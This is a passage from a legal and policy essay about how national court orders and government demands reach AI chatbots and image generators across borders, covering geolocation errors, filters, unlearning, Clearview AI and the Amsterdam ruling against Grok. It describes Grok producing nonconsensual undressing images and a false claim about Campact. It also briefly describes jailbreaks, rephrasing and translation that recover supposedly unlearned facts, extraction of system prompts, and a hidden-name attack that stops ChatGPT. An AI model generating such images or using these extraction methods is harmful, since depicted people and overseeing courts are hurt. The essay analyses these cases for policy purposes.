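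These totals are weak evidence of copying because they do not separate worldwide demands from local ones. Google's figures also include requests to check whether something breaks the company's own rules. Meta does report worldwide demands separately, on a page announced in its *Progress on Our Commitment to Transparency* (2021). Meta's *Global restrictions* still calls such demands "uncommon". So governments ask for much more than they used to, but they rarely ask Meta to act worldwide.

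Forum shopping would make copying less important. If claimants from anywhere could sue in one willing country, that country's courts could affect readers everywhere even if no other country followed. The Italian ruling protected a claimant who lived and worked outside Europe, which shows that a court might not require a strong local connection, though nothing suggests that this claimant was forum shopping.

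### Whether providers obey

Google obeyed the Canadian order worldwide. In Australia and British Columbia, X only geoblocked the content, and Meta says it strongly opposes worldwide demands and pursues every available appeal. Companies seem much more willing to comply with a government's demands within its borders than worldwide.

Meta's *Case studies* gives two recent examples from Vietnam. In August 2026, the Ministry of Public Security told Meta to restrict 100 Facebook pages and profiles linked to overseas political organizations and activists. Meta could have faced penalties or restrictions on its services in the country. It temporarily hid 23 of them from users in Vietnam and did nothing about the other 77. The ministry also wanted Threads, Meta's text-based social network, to limit the spread of posts about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta left the posts up but removed certain topics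 from the list of trending subjects in Vietnam, which it said it did to keep Threads available there.

In these cases, a government threatened Meta's access to a whole market and got a partial, local restriction. That counts against the prediction that every country's bans will apply everywhere. But Meta could do this because it can hide a page country by country. A company without that option would have to choose between obeying everywhere and risking its access to the market.

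The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, which took no side on who should win the Canadian case, made a different objection. It argued in its brief that the role of comity "should not be overstated", because Canadian courts can refuse to enforce a foreign order that offends Canadian public policy. This answers the fear that Canadian judges would have to help foreign censors. But a court's refusal gives readers less protection, because a company may still obey the order to safeguard its business in the country that made it, as Google did in British Columbia even after an American court had ruled in its favor.

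Worldwide removal can also happen without a worldwide order. In August 2026 a Saudi regulator asked Meta to restrict 183 accounts, pages and profiles, including political satire and reporting on regional conflicts. Meta restricted 91 of them in Saudi Arabia and removed the other 92 for breaking its own rules, which apply everywhere. Meta does not say what kinds of material it removed. On Tumblr, which Automattic owns, removals under the company's rules are even more common. In the first half of 2025, Automattic removed material for breaking its policies in 85 percent of the government demands it received, and solely because of the demand in 4 percent. The shares for the previous six months were 95 and 2 percent.

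If the material did break the company's rules, the government only pointed it out. But a company under pressure may read its rules more broadly or write stricter ones, and it would then count the result as ordinary moderation in its transparency reports. A company may also apply one region's law everywhere because a single version is cheaper to run. This is called the Brussels effect when the law comes from the EU.

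### How much the bans overlap

Suppose 50 countries each ban 2 percent of the answers a chatbot would otherwise give, and the provider obeys every ban worldwide. If the bans are independent, meaning that an answer banned in one country is no more or less likely to be banned in another, each ban removes 2 percent of the answers the others leave. About 36 percent of the answers (0.98 to the 50th power) then survive. If all 50 countries ban the same 2 percent, 98 percent survive. If the provider instead applies each ban only in the country that made it, users in each of those countries keep 98 percent, no matter how much the bans differ.

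If no two countries ban the same answer, 50 bans of 2 percent each remove every answer, which is worse than the result with independent bans. The table also shows a case in which every country bans the same 1 percent of answers and another 1 percent independently, and the results if the provider obeys only ten countries.

| Worldwide bans obeyed | All the same | Half shared | Independent | No overlap |
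|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 89% | 82% | 80% |
| 50 | 98% | 60% | 36% | 0% |

The number of countries a provider obeys therefore matters a lot, unless they all ban the same things. That number depends mostly on how many countries it has something to lose in.

The 2 percent figure is only an illustration and is probably too high for most countries. If each of the 50 countries banned an independent 0.1 percent of answers, about 95 percent would remain. But bans aren't spread evenly across topics, so a ban on 0.1 percent of all answers could remove most of a chatbot's answers about one government.

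Child sexual abuse imagery is close to the first column of results because nearly every country bans it. Once a provider has obeyed one worldwide order, the other 49 remove very little more. But countries may treat pictures of fictional people differently, so the Amsterdam judge limited that part of the Grok order to the Netherlands.

Political insult is close to the last column, because governments mostly want to suppress criticism of themselves. Of the 279 removal requests that Bangladesh sent Google in the first half of 2025, 181 concerned "government criticism", according to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025*. Few other governments have reason to ban criticism of the Bangladeshi government. In 2017 an Indian government agency asked Automattic to remove a site over objectionable comments about a judge. If every country could remove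 criticism of its own officials worldwide, the bans would hardly overlap, so together they would make it hard for people to read criticism of any government, including their own.

The Tumblr figures suggest more overlap than these examples do, since most of the demands concerned material the platform already prohibited. But they compare governments' demands with one American company's rules, so they do not show how far the laws of any two countries agree. The average also hides differences between countries. In the first half of 2025, Automattic found a breach of its policies in all 24 demands from South Korea, but in only 76 percent of the 97 from Russia.

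Defamation orders rarely overlap either, because each concerns particular claims about a particular person. An order for the woman in A removes one allegation from the chatbot's answers, and only an enormous number of such orders would shrink those answers noticeably. The loss falls mostly on the few people who want to know about her, such as an employer in B.

### Whether local limits are enough

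The Canadian Civil Liberties Association wanted courts to limit most orders to a search engine's national site, which in Canada meant google.ca. Blocking content by the user's location works much better, and large platforms now do it in bulk. According to Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications*, Meta restricted more than 18 million pieces of content on Facebook in the first three months of 2025 after governments claimed that the content broke local or national law. The counts are very large partly because some countries require Meta to restrict content automatically.

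Those numbers show that platforms can apply local limits, but not that the limits protect victims enough. The British Columbia association pointed out that some people would have no effective remedy without a worldwide order. Others would have to bring the same case in several countries, which few individuals can afford. For example, a block in Canada could not stop Equustek from losing sales abroad or people in other countries from seeing the intimate image of TR.

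Local limits work best when a law is meant to control what people in one country see. A government that forbids insults to its president can use a local block to keep most of its citizens from reading them. It may also want to silence critics in exile, as Vietnam's list of overseas activists suggests, but a court in another country has no reason to help.

The race-to-the-bottom argument is therefore strongest against worldwide bans on political speech, where countries' laws differ most and a local block achieves most of what a government can fairly ask. It is weakest against worldwide bans on child abuse imagery, where countries largely agree and a local block leaves the victim exposed everywhere else. The case of the woman in A falls between the two. Her order would remove very little, but people in B may lawfully read what it removes, and a filter in A would prevent most of the damage if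 her life is centered there.

### Bans and required answers

A chatbot can satisfy every ban at once by refusing to answer. If country A forbids the bribery allegation and country B forbids criticism of its army, the provider can make the chatbot decline both subjects for everyone without breaking either country's law. The version of comity that requires a conflict between laws therefore offers little protection as bans accumulate.

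Rules that require a particular answer can conflict. Suppose countries A and B both claim an island, and each requires chatbots to tell every user that the island belongs to it. No single answer satisfies both laws, and refusing to answer breaks both. The provider has to give different answers in different countries or leave one of them. In court, it would at least be able to show that the two laws conflict.

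In July 2025, the United States adopted a rule about how AI models should answer, though only for models that the federal government buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order by President Trump, tells agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

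The neutrality principle is largely a ban, and a model could satisfy much of it by staying silent. The truth-seeking principle comes closer to requiring an answer. The order also suggests that refusing is not always safe, since it complains about a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups.

A worldwide order from another country could conflict with this. Suppose the allegation against the woman in A is true, but A's law lets her suppress it because the events happened long ago. The provider retrains its only model to avoid the subject. An American official who asks about her then gets a refusal or a misleading answer. The refusal might be acceptable, since it contains nothing false, but the misleading answer would be hard to reconcile with truth-seeking. If the provider failed to fix the problem within a reasonable time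 and the agency ended the contract, the provider would have to pay to take the model out of service.

The order is milder than a law covering all chatbots. It states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market, and it directs the budget office to let companies comply in different ways. Companies may meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing a system prompt or test results, usually without revealing the model's weights. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems.

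The American order allows ideological judgments that users can easily discover. That flexibility could ease a conflict with China's content rules, which call for models to uphold official values, but it would not extend to false answers to factual questions. A provider that wanted to sell to both governments would probably need two versions of its model, or at least two sets of instructions and filters, and a way to keep them separate.

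## Can a model behave differently in each country?

To obey A's law only in A, a provider has to recognize which requests the law covers and then treat them differently, and it can make mistakes at either step.

A provider can treat countries differently without changing the model itself. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that prompts and further training can adapt one base model to very different tasks without rebuilding it. They conclude that rules aimed at the model are poorly targeted and that regulators should focus on particular uses. The same flexibility lets a provider run one set of weights worldwide and add country A's rule in a layer on top.

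### Finding out where a user is

Providers usually infer a user's country from the IP address. Commercial databases list a likely location for each block of addresses, and a provider can look up every request as it arrives. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) checked four of these databases against 37,302 observations with known locations in 175 countries. Each database listed the wrong country less than 1 percent of the time.

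That figure describes users who aren't hiding their location, because the researchers removed addresses that appeared in several places to exclude VPNs and shared connections. The mistakes are also concentrated in certain places, so accuracy in a small country can be much worse than the average. Two of the databases, for example, listed 167 observations from satellite connections in Fiji as being in the United States. On mobile networks, the typical error was around 200 kilometers, compared with 3 to 16 for fixed connections. An error of 200 kilometers usually leaves a user in the right country but may put them in the wrong province.

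Users who want to avoid a rule can use a VPN. When Britain began requiring age checks in 2025, daily users of VPN apps doubled to about 1.5 million, then fell to 900,000 by November, according to Ofcom figures cited by the UK government. It is unclear how many were children. A provider could respond by applying A's rule to everyone who uses a VPN, but those users might be anywhere. Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* similarly objects that British measures against VPNs would also affect people in countries without age checks.

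Payment details are harder to fake, but a bank card shows the bank's location rather than the user's. A student from A who studies in B may still pay with a card from A, and people who use a chatbot for free have no card on file. An identity document usually shows nationality, which matters for an order like the US directive against Anthropic, but it doesn't show the user's current location. Checking documents would also mean collecting them from every user, though A's law doesn't concern the vast majority of them.

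### What a small error rate does

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, 3 percent of them from country A, and the provider restricts every request that a location test places in A. The test is wrong 2 percent of the time, both for users in A and for users elsewhere. It misses 600 of the 30,000 requests from A, and the provider wrongly restricts 19,400 of the 970,000 from elsewhere. About 40 percent of the restricted requests therefore come from outside A, even though the test is right 98 percent of the time, because requests from outside A far outnumber those from inside it.

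For a simple lookup of IP addresses, 19,400 is probably far too high. When a database gets a foreign user's country wrong, it usually places them in a third country rather than in A. If 2 percent of foreign users are misplaced, and they are spread across countries in proportion to traffic, only about 580 are placed in A. A figure of 19,400 becomes realistic if the provider treats everyone whose location is doubtful as being in A.

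A provider can combine two signals, such as the IP address and the country of the user's account. If each is wrong 2 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the results depend heavily on how it combines them:

| The provider applies A's rule if | Requests from A that escape | Foreign requests it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| the one signal it checks points to A | 600 | 19,400 |
| both signals point to A | 1,188 | 388 |
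| either signal points to A | 12 | 38,412 |

Real signals are not fully independent, but the trade-off remains. If a court in A fines the provider for every escape and doesn't consider users abroad, the provider has a strong reason to choose the last row, where the order restricts more people outside A than inside it.

How much this matters depends on what the provider restricts. A filter that blocks only the bribery allegation will affect hardly any of those 38,412 requests, because almost none will be about the woman. If the provider closes its service in A, all of those users lose the chatbot.

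### Instructions and filters for one country

Once the provider has decided that a request comes from A, the easiest change is to add a line about the woman to the system prompt. The model may not follow that line, and a user may get the chatbot to reveal its instructions, which now contain the allegation. The method also doesn't scale well. If A's courts issued 10,000 such orders and each took 30 words, the model would have to process 300,000 words before every answer, unless the provider added a lookup that inserted only the relevant line.

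OpenAI is already making local versions of ChatGPT. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot for students in Estonia that adapts ChatGPT to the local curriculum and teaching methods. A local version may change language or tone, but the company rules out changing "the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI says it has also promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

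OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says localization may not override its more binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". So a government should not be able to get a friendlier account of its history just by asking for one, but it might by passing a law.

OpenAI says that when it leaves something out of a response for legal reasons, it will tell the user in that response, naming the type of information and the reason without revealing the content. This protects readers, but a notice that the chatbot has withheld an allegation about the woman would reveal to users in A that the allegation exists. She might well prefer that the chatbot give no notice, and the court might agree with her.

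Filters are more reliable than instructions because they work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. The provider can switch one on for A alone. No public figures seem to exist on what a filter for one country costs or how often it fails, but a well-known episode shows how a crude one behaves.

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it had to write "David Mayer". They soon found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. OpenAI's models could still produce the names for developers who used its programming interface, so the filter was in the ChatGPT product rather than in the model itself.

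According to The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, OpenAI said that a tool had mistakenly flagged Mayer's name for privacy protection and that the company had fixed the problem. It added that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, but declined to comment on individual cases.

The role of legal complaints is only inferred, though the inference is stronger for some names than for others. It is strongest for Hood, an Australian mayor whose story is close to that of the invented woman in A. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had told people he served a prison sentence for bribery, when he says he exposed the bribery. He threatened to sue. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI settled in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements, and it suspects that the name filter began with that settlement.

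One account concluded that all the names ChatGPT blocked were probably on the list because of complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called that speculation, but guessed that Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, was there because he had used the GDPR to ask OpenAI to delete his data. Turley had publicly complained about a fabricated harassment scandal but told reporters that he hadn't sued. Zittrain said he had never asked for anything, and Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation, was not blocked. Complaints therefore probably explain only some of the names.

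The filter blocked true statements about Hood along with the false one, and it affected everyone who shared a blocked name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. One engineer also showed that an attacker could stop a conversation by hiding the name in faint type inside an image.

The filter also did not appear to be limited by country. Writers at the American publications Ars Technica and Techdirt ran into the block on Hood's name, although his complaint came from Australia. If the complaint caused the block, a threat of legal action in one country removed his name from ChatGPT's answers in another without a court order.

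OpenAI has since published a procedure for such requests, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. Anyone may ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers by submitting links to the relevant chats and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. The company doesn't say whether a successful request applies in one country or in all of them, the same question Google fought over with the French data protection authority.

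### Changing the weights

The weights are the hardest part of the system to vary by country, because retraining a provider's only model changes it for everyone. To limit the change to one country, the provider needs a second model or a small set of extra weights that it loads only for users there. It then has to test and run the additional version, and repeat that work for every new model it releases.

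Some providers may find it worthwhile to train a version of a model for a whole country, but it would make little sense to do that for a single defamation order. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes a reported plan to further train an existing OpenAI model to suit the dialect, culture and law of the United Arab Emirates.

The training would not reliably remove the allegation either. Researchers call the attempt to make a trained model forget something "unlearning". Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, found that several methods passed the standard tests on a small model, yet hostile prompts still extracted the supposedly forgotten facts almost as often as before. The facts concerned fictitious authors, so the exact rates may not carry over to a commercial chatbot, but other research has found similar weaknesses. *SoK* (2025),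 a survey of the field, concluded that one common family of methods suppresses knowledge without erasing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists earlier experiments in which models produced supposedly forgotten information after researchers rephrased a question, translated it or added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions.

Forgotten knowledge also returns when someone trains the model a little more, sometimes on material unrelated to the deleted facts. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that this happens because existing methods mostly change the dominant components of the model's internal representations, and further training easily reverses those changes. They made forgetting considerably more durable by targeting minor components instead. Relearning remains a particular worry for open-weight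 models, though, because anyone who has the file can retrain the model.

Users of a hosted model normally can't access its weights, so the main risk is that someone recovers the allegation with a clever prompt. Unlearning might be enough for a court that only requires the provider to "seriously discourage" people from finding the allegation, as the CJEU put it for search engines. An employer who types the woman's name and asks an ordinary question would probably not see it. A court that demands complete removal should not accept a provider's test results without scrutiny, and the provider would be unwise to promise complete removal.

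Combining unlearning with a filter gives a provider more protection than using either alone. The provider can limit the filter to country A, but the unlearning also changes the answers in country B unless the provider pays for a second version of the model.

### When the rule depends on the person in the picture

So far A's rule has depended on the user's location. The Amsterdam court's ban on undressing images depends instead on where the person in the picture lives, and a provider usually has no information about that.

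Suppose a provider receives another 1,000,000 requests, this time to alter photographs of real people, and 3 percent of the photographs show residents of A. Better location databases wouldn't help the provider identify the 30,000 requests that the order covers. If it can't identify them some other way, it can either block all 1,000,000 requests, including 970,000 that the order doesn't cover, or block none and violate the order.

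The user's location is a poor substitute for the residence of the person shown. Suppose people in A make 24,000 of the 30,000 requests that show A's residents, perhaps because they upload pictures of people they know. A provider that knew every user's location and restricted only users in A would still miss the other 6,000. It would also restrict people in A who upload photographs of people living elsewhere. xAI made part of its January 2026 restriction on such images depend on the user's country, which it can at least estimate.

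An order that protects one named woman is much easier to obey, because the court has already established who she is and the provider only has to recognize her. The provider may still confuse her with somebody who has the same name. For example, the theater historian David Mayer spent his last years having trouble with banks and airlines because a Chechen rebel had used his name as an alias.

A court won't necessarily be more lenient with a provider that cannot sort people by country. Clearview AI argued in British Columbia that it could not do this, and the argument made its position worse.

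Clearview, an American company, sells facial recognition, mostly to police and other government agencies. Its software copies faces from public websites, including Facebook and YouTube, wherever the people are. By 2023 it had 30 billion images. In 2020, while Canadian privacy commissioners were investigating it, Clearview stopped selling its service in Canada but kept collecting faces there. In December 2021 British Columbia's commissioner told it not to offer the service in the province, and to make "best efforts" to stop collecting the faces of people there without their consent and to delete those it already had.

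Clearview argued that it had no business in British Columbia, and that any collection there was incidental because its software did not take location into account. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), Justice Iyer, writing for a unanimous Court of Appeal for British Columbia, concluded instead that access to the province was essential to Clearview's business, because the company needed faces from all over the world and said it could not exclude British Columbia. This supported a "real and substantial connection" between the company and the province. She also relied on the importance of privacy, and on the fact that Clearview's argument would put any company that gathers personal information worldwide beyond the reach of local privacy law.

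Clearview had weakened its case by agreeing, in an Illinois lawsuit, to stop acquiring the faces of that state's residents and to keep customers from searching those it already had. It told the commissioner that it couldn't do the same for British Columbia but never explained why, and the lower court had dismissed this as a "bald assertion", according to Biometric Update. Iyer thought the words "best efforts" were reasonable in the circumstances because they required Clearview to meet with the commissioner and satisfy him about what it could do.

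The ruling concerns the province's power over the company. The order covered only people in British Columbia, so the case doesn't show that a company that cannot sort people by location must apply an order everywhere. But a chatbot provider takes a risk if it tells a court in country A, "we have one model and cannot carve out your country." The provider may mean this as a reason for a narrower order, but the court may take it as a reason to assert power over the provider in the first place. The comparison with this case is closest for companies that collect training data from the whole web. *Beyond BC*, a commentary by the law firm BLG, advises them to review their data sources and training methods in light of the decision.

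Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada in April 2026 for permission to appeal, and the court's record of the case showed no decision by early June (*Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia*, 2026). Britain's Court of Appeal scheduled three days in October for a similar dispute over how far UK data protection law reaches, in which Clearview is contesting a £7.5 million fine (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

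### The Brussels effect

A provider that can divide its service by country may still decide not to. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for this in 2012, with EU rules in mind. In her account, the effect requires a market too valuable to leave, strict rules that the authorities can enforce, and a product that is difficult or expensive to split into versions. The company then applies the strictest rule everywhere, even if no authority orders it to.

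Suppose a separate version for A would cost a provider $2 million a year. If applying A's rule to everybody would cost it only $500,000 in lost business elsewhere, it will probably do that. If it would lose $10 million, the separate version is cheaper and is worth making as long as A brings in more than $2 million. If A brings in less, the provider does best to leave A.

Limiting a filter for one name to one country might take little work, but applying it everywhere has almost no downside, since few people abroad will ever ask about an Australian mayor. If OpenAI did block Hood's name because of his complaint, then a complaint from Victoria led to a worldwide filter, which is a small example of the Brussels effect.

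When a rule was expensive to follow and the feature was valuable, companies have often withheld the product or feature where the rule applied. Clearview gave up its Canadian customers instead of changing its product. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would withhold Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from users in the EU that year, blaming the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. It released the features on iPhones in Europe the following spring. In September 2025 it withheld live translation through AirPods from people who were in the EU and had an account registered there, then released the feature in Europe that December. Because the restriction required both conditions, it spared visitors with foreign accounts but also let Europeans with foreign accounts use the feature.

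Meta used a legal barrier rather than a technical one for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, an open-weight model it released in September 2024. The license gave no rights to people domiciled in the EU or companies based there, though they could use products that others had built with these versions. Location checks could control access to Meta's own download page, but not to copies that other people shared.

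These cases count against the idea that one region's rules automatically become everyone's. But they mostly involve whole functions, which a company can switch off for a region without changing the model. An order to suppress one allegation is more likely to affect users everywhere, because a company has little reason to make a separate version for it and foreign users won't protest if they don't know what is missing. Europeans noticed at once that their phones lacked a feature, but an employer in B who asks a chatbot about the woman and gets a bland answer has no reason to suspect that a court in A is responsible.

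## Orders against chatbot and image outputs

On 29 December 2025 Elon Musk announced that X's users could have Grok edit images posted on the platform. Users quickly noticed that Grok was undressing people in images and posting the results publicly, whereas few people abroad would notice that a chatbot had stopped repeating one allegation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

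The Dutch foundation Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. It wrote to the companies behind X and Grok on 4 February 2026 and at first got no reply. Its *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026) followed on 24 February, and the Amsterdam District Court ruled on 26 March. Jahangir calls this the first European ruling to impose a binding injunction on an AI image generator over AI-generated sexual abuse content.

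Offlimits sued xAI, X Corp. and X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC). xAI offers Grok on grok.com and in a separate app. XIUC, based in Dublin, runs the social network X in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). X Corp., based in Texas, runs X everywhere else.

### What xAI restricted in January 2026

xAI had changed Grok several times before Offlimits sued. Around 4 January it strengthened the filters that reject requests for sexualized images of children. Around 9 January it limited image generation to paying users, which made it harder to act anonymously but didn't in itself prevent any image. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

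The payment rule and the editing restriction applied to users everywhere, but xAI also used a geoblock. Satter, Wang and Dastin report that the company said it stopped users from generating such images in jurisdictions where they are illegal.

The companies' lawyers later wrote that by 20 January xAI had put stricter safeguards in place "globally, including in the Netherlands". If so, xAI was already applying much of the restriction worldwide two months before the Dutch order. The lawyers said the safeguards covered Grok inside X and on grok.com but didn't mention the separate app, and the judge saw no reason for leaving it out.

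### The tests that made the judge doubt the safeguards

On 16 January The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and posted the videos on X. The companies nevertheless told Offlimits on 6 March that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still allowed intimate images of real people without their consent.

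Three days later Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing. Grok made the video without checking whether he had agreed. Offlimits also obtained images of a fictional girl whom it described as about 14, one of them clearly sexualized but not explicitly nude. The judge left open whether that image was illegal, since a fictional person's age can't be established. The image still gave the judge a reason to doubt the filters, because it suggested that users could test their limits.

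The companies repeated the prompts and reported that Grok inside X refused them. That was weak evidence about the other ways of reaching Grok, and an image model can respond differently to the same prompt. The companies had not tested any prompts that gave an age under 18 because doing so is illegal, which leaves providers without the most direct test of such a filter. But a company that can't run that test shouldn't claim that its filter never fails, and these companies had also told the court that perfect compliance was technically impossible.

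Because this was an interim case, reasonable doubt about whether the safeguards worked was enough for the judge to grant the bans. Offlimits did not have to show how often they failed. The companies could have tried to answer that doubt with failure rates from their own tests on adults, but they mostly described their measures.

### X Corp. and users outside Europe

The judge barred xAI from digitally undressing residents of the Netherlands without their consent, wherever the user is, and from producing or spreading child sexual abuse imagery in the Netherlands. The case against X Corp. was harder because the company offers no services in the Netherlands. Offlimits wanted both X companies to stop offering Grok on X for as long as Grok violated either ban.

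The judge granted that request in full against XIUC. In paragraph 4.24 of the judgment, the judge explained why X Corp. got a narrower order, which applies only while Grok breaks the ban on undressing residents. Images of residents cause harm in the Netherlands even when X Corp. helps spread them abroad. But the judge held that the court had no international jurisdiction to apply the other ban to X Corp., because that would mean judging images of fictional people that were shown abroad. When an image of a fictional child is shown abroad, no depicted person in the Netherlands is harmed.

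This part of the judgment is confusing because an earlier paragraph finds that the court has jurisdiction over X Corp. for the claims about child abuse imagery, under a Dutch rule that lets a court hear closely connected claims together. The two passages fit together best if the earlier one allows the court to hear the claim against X Corp. and paragraph 4.24 limits the reach of its order, so that the court could not control what the company showed people abroad.

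The order against X Corp. reaches further than most accounts of the case suggest. It forbids the company from offering Grok "as part of the X platform" during a breach, without naming any territory. X Corp. runs X only outside the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, so the order can affect only users outside those areas. Read literally, it would require X Corp. to remove Grok from X in countries such as the United States and Japan because Grok was digitally undressing people in the Netherlands. XIUC would have to do the same in about 30 European countries. The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* reported instead that X could not offer Grok in the Netherlands until Grok complied, but the order contains no such limit.

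The judge didn't discuss comity or the interests of users in those countries. Both sides had assumed in their arguments that Dutch law applied, and the judge treated this as a choice of Dutch law. The companies also said they shared Offlimits' aims. A defendant that wants the court to consider foreign law has to raise it, and nothing in the judgment suggests that these companies did.

### Whether the function has to stop everywhere

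Offlimits considers the ban worldwide in practice because Grok doesn't check where people live. Its lawyer Karlijn Han told Jahangir that Grok and X had to stop offering the undressing function "not only in the Netherlands. But everywhere."

Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), the official Dutch text, records that Offlimits asked for a ban on undressing people without their consent, "in any event" if they live in the Netherlands. The judge limited the ban to residents of the Netherlands and dismissed the rest of the claim. Offlimits announced that the court had granted all its claims, but the judge had rejected the part that could have protected people in other countries.

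The ban also protects a different group from the "Dutch people" Han described. It covers a Brazilian who lives in Utrecht but not a Dutch citizen who lives in São Paulo. The judgment is inconsistent on this point, since paragraph 4.24 refers once to images of Dutch people, but the order uses residence.

The Amsterdam order bars X from offering Grok while Grok "acts in breach" of the bans, which suggests that somebody must actually have produced a forbidden image. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, however, describes X as unable to offer Grok for as long as anyone can still exploit it to make illegal content. On that view, Grok's mere ability to make such images would be a breach.

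xAI could keep the function without finding out where anyone lives, because the ban covers only people who have not expressly consented. It could let adults verify that a photograph shows themselves and refuse to undress anyone else. Such a check would work the same way in every country and would give people outside the Netherlands the protection that the judge declined to order.

So Offlimits is right about the practical effect only if xAI checks neither residence nor consent. xAI could start checking either one without asking the court to change its order.

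### What a breach would cost

The penalty of €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million, applies to each of the three companies separately, so together they could owe €30 million after 100 days. The money would go to Offlimits. The judge noted that the companies would pay nothing if they had made such images impossible, as they said they had.

A company owes the same penalty for one forbidden image in a day as for a thousand, so even a very good filter could be expensive. Suppose people try to make sexualized images at the rate they were produced in those 11 days, about 273,000 a day, and the filter stops 99.9 percent of attempts. About 273 images a day would get through. If residents of the Netherlands appeared in them in proportion to their share of the world's population, roughly 0.2 percent, there would be about 0.6 forbidden images a day. At least one would appear on about 45 percent of days,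 so xAI would reach its €10 million cap in a little over seven months. If the filter let through a tenth as many images, reaching the cap would take more than four years.

These figures probably overstate the risk, because many of the 3 million images would not have broken the Dutch ban and Offlimits would never learn of most breaches. It would also have trouble proving the breaches it did learn of. A test image made from a staff member's photograph wouldn't break the ban if that person had consented to the undressing. Offlimits would probably have to find a resident of the Netherlands who had not consented, and show on which days Grok had made images of them.

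The order took effect immediately. According to Jahangir, the companies had ten working days from receiving the judgment to confirm in writing how they were complying, although the published text sets no such deadline. By early December 2026, neither side appears to have announced an appeal or a penalty payment, so it is hard to tell whether the ruling changed Grok or only added penalties for failures of the safeguards xAI already had.

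XIUC is the easiest of the three companies to collect from, because EU countries generally enforce one another's civil judgments without a new trial. Offlimits would need American courts to enforce the order against xAI or X Corp. at home, and xAI has already made a free speech argument there against a Minnesota law. The law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts that the original photograph did not show. *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the First Amendment protects such tools.

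Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request to stop Minnesota's ban on "nudification" apps from taking effect on 1 August. Сизов (2026), in *Суддя відхиляє прохання xAI заблокувати заборону Міннесоти на додатки для «оголення»*, quotes the judge as observing that xAI had waited to act until three days before that date, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court had blocked the law by early October.

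That does not settle what an American court would do with the Dutch order, which covers only images made without consent. But it weakens the claim of Otto Volgenant, another Offlimits lawyer, that undressing people without their explicit consent is not permitted anywhere in the world. If every country agreed, imposing the Dutch rule on others would raise little concern. Countries seem to agree more about publishing the images than about the tools that make them. Since 2025, American federal law has made it a crime to knowingly publish such deepfakes of an identifiable person, while the Minnesota dispute is about whether a state may ban a tool that can produce them.

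In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). An order that only forbids sexualized images of her might avoid the problem of identifying a whole country's residents, because xAI would know whose face to look for. A broader order for safeguards could raise the same question as in Amsterdam of whether they have to protect people outside the country.

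### Orders about false statements

The woman in A has more in common with Campact, a German campaign organization. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI after Grok falsely claimed on X that taxpayers' money helped fund Campact. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement because it appeared under Grok's account. The Amsterdam judge left open whether xAI was liable for Grok's images.

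The Hamburg approach would help the woman in A if the provider blamed its users for the bribery allegation. It is less clear how well the approach fits a private chat. Grok had posted its answer about Campact publicly, so X could delete the post or hide it from users in Germany, as it could with a person's post. The provider in B could control only future answers, and it would need a filter that detects equivalent statements.

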